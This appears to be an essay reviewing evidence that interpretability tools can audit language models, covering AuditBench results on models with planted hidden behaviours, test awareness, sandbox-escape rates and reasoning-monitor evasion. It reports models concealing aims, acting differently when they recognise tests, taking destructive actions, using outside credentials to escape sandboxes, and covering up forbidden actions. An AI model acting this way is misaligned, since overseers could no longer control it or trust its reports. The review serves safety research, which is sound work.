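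The three best tools all work without reading or changing the model's internal activity. Five tools that do read or change it helped only on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, agents with these tools did three to four points worse than agents that could only chat.

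Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they were useful in some cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In 16 audits of one such model, the agent succeeded once by chatting and eight times with an autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With either of two outside tools, it succeeded 15 times.

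The agent often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheats at programming, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also followed false leads, because models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

### What this implies for human auditors

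AuditBench compares tools used by one AI agent, so it doesn't show that people would also do better examining a model from outside. A programmer who saw the feature for competition formats might have thought to check whether the model cheats on tests. Expertise seems most likely to help with connecting a feature to a suspicion, but nobody has tested this by giving human experts the same models and tools.

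The ranking of the tools may also depend partly on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. Having a model continue raw text worked especially well when it had learned the behaviour from documents, probably because it then wrote more text like those documents. A hidden aim that arose by accident would not have been learned from such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow extra training may leave clearer traces inside a model than an aim that develops gradually. If so, real models would be harder to inspect than these.

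*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer tool that has done better. It consists of two copies of a language model, trained together. One describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The paper reports that agents with this tool did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. That removes the main doubt about the auditing game, though the tool was tested on far fewer models than AuditBench covers. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so a fluent description still needs checking.

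AuditBench has a more basic limit as evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to guess, so the results give no false-alarm rate. An auditor of a real model has to be able to conclude that there is nothing to find. The best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of audits. Even if we assume no false alarms, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 (1/0.42), enough to raise a 50% probability that a model is sound to 70%. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%. Under the same assumption, a clean result for one of these models would raise 50% to only 56%.

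Repeating one kind of audit may not help much, and running several kinds is more useful, because a given tool detects some behaviours easily and almost always misses others. The agent identified models that show strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits by chatting with them. It rarely identified models that praise only Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. Having the models write the user's next message did help, because they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

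### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic has used evidence from inside several models before releasing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had recognised that it was being tested, a problem Neel Nanda also described in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved more often, so part of the perfect score had depended on recognising the tests.

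This is the closest that work on language models has come to the review of the scan reader. The researchers named a cue that should make no difference, found it inside the model, and showed by intervention that it did make a difference. They could do this because they were looking for one specific cue.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of the model's internal activity to find cases where that activity represented the situation as a test but the model's output didn't mention it. They checked these findings with other interpretability tools and by varying the prompts.

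Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have also used evidence from inside the model to study misbehaviour. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation that were active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. If so, training the model to recognise forbidden actions would not be enough to prevent them.

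All of these findings concern something present in the model, so they don't require a complete reading of it. But they do depend on how researchers label its activity. A pattern that researchers call "concealment" might be active because the model is trying to hide something, or because it is considering whether someone else is. Checks by independent methods, like those on Opus 4.6, help distinguish these cases.

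### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew on interpretability research as well as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the underlying model before release.

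One of its uses was to count how often the model treated a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant internal readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of the model's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

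A language model made this judgement, not a domain expert. Other AI judges have accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible justification, so the 43% figure needs a control. Researchers could score transcripts from real use in the same way, or transcripts in which they had suppressed the representation of being tested. If these also scored 6 or more about 40% of the time, the 43% would mean very little.

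If the figure is roughly right, it makes some of the other evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic also put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop could be a large improvement, or the newest model may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

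A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models which reason a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so test awareness doesn't make tests worthless.

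Anthropic's argument for low risk consists of numbered claims, which the company updates for each new model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic weakened two supporting claims in the latest update because the model had become more capable, but kept the conclusion because it thought the conclusion had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but worried that if each update measures only a small change from the last model, the company could keep using an argument long after it had stopped being believable.

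OpenAI relies on three sources of evidence, all from outside the model: fixed sets of tests, observation of models during training and real use, and AI auditors that try to provoke misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make such auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, and doesn't mention inspecting internal activity. Google DeepMind also used tests of the model's abilities to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, and external reviewers examined that argument.

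OpenAI gets some of its external evidence from monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and this source is becoming less reliable. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading these monitors in some tests. OpenAI is also starting to get help with internal evidence from Goodfire, one of the four organisations it will host. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

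### How much to expect from inspection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an ambitious case for inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, which could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would train a model by other means and use the scan as an independent check. A model can learn to pass any test that its training rewards, so a check kept out of training is more informative. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

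In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that people could explain large networks by tracing each part, comparing them to brains and other complex systems that can't be explained this way. They argued that an explanation short enough to understand would leave out too much, and that years of work had produced few practical results. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity without first working out the underlying mechanism. Their argument conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand any network that generalises well. That conjecture remains unproven for anything as large as a language model. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference quite well, since it required a representation of being tested but no account of the circuits that produce it.

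Nanda, who led the study of the clock-face addition network and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between these two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that neither inspection nor testing from outside is likely to detect deception with high reliability. Researchers can't be sure they have found everything in a model, so they can't show deception is absent. But inspection may catch some of what other methods miss, so it is worth having as one layer of defence. How much it adds depends on whether its mistakes differ from those of the other layers, as with a panel of radiologists.

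By December 2025, Nanda's team had largely stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they would work directly on safety problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem they expect later. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was their motivating example. A proxy task makes it harder for researchers to mistake a convincing explanation for a correct one, because the explanation has to help with something they can measure.

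Critics reply that people seldom know in advance what a deep discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, and might never have started if they had considered only work likely to prove useful within ten years. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't help anyone deciding now whether to release a model, since a safety case can't rely on understanding that researchers only hope to gain later.

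Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, and that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. People who read only the outputs may therefore catch less. Lindsey still includes basic research among the team's priorities.

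Barez and colleagues focus their November 2026 survey on whether any of this makes models safer. They treat studying internal mechanisms as one method among many, and list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks. That risk is greatest when a developer uses inspection to argue that nothing is wrong.

Much of the work Lindsey describes has a narrower purpose. Claude models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team investigates what a model was "thinking" at the time. Everyone agrees that the event happened, and the researchers have a transcript of it. They can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again, so they don't have to read the rest of the network.
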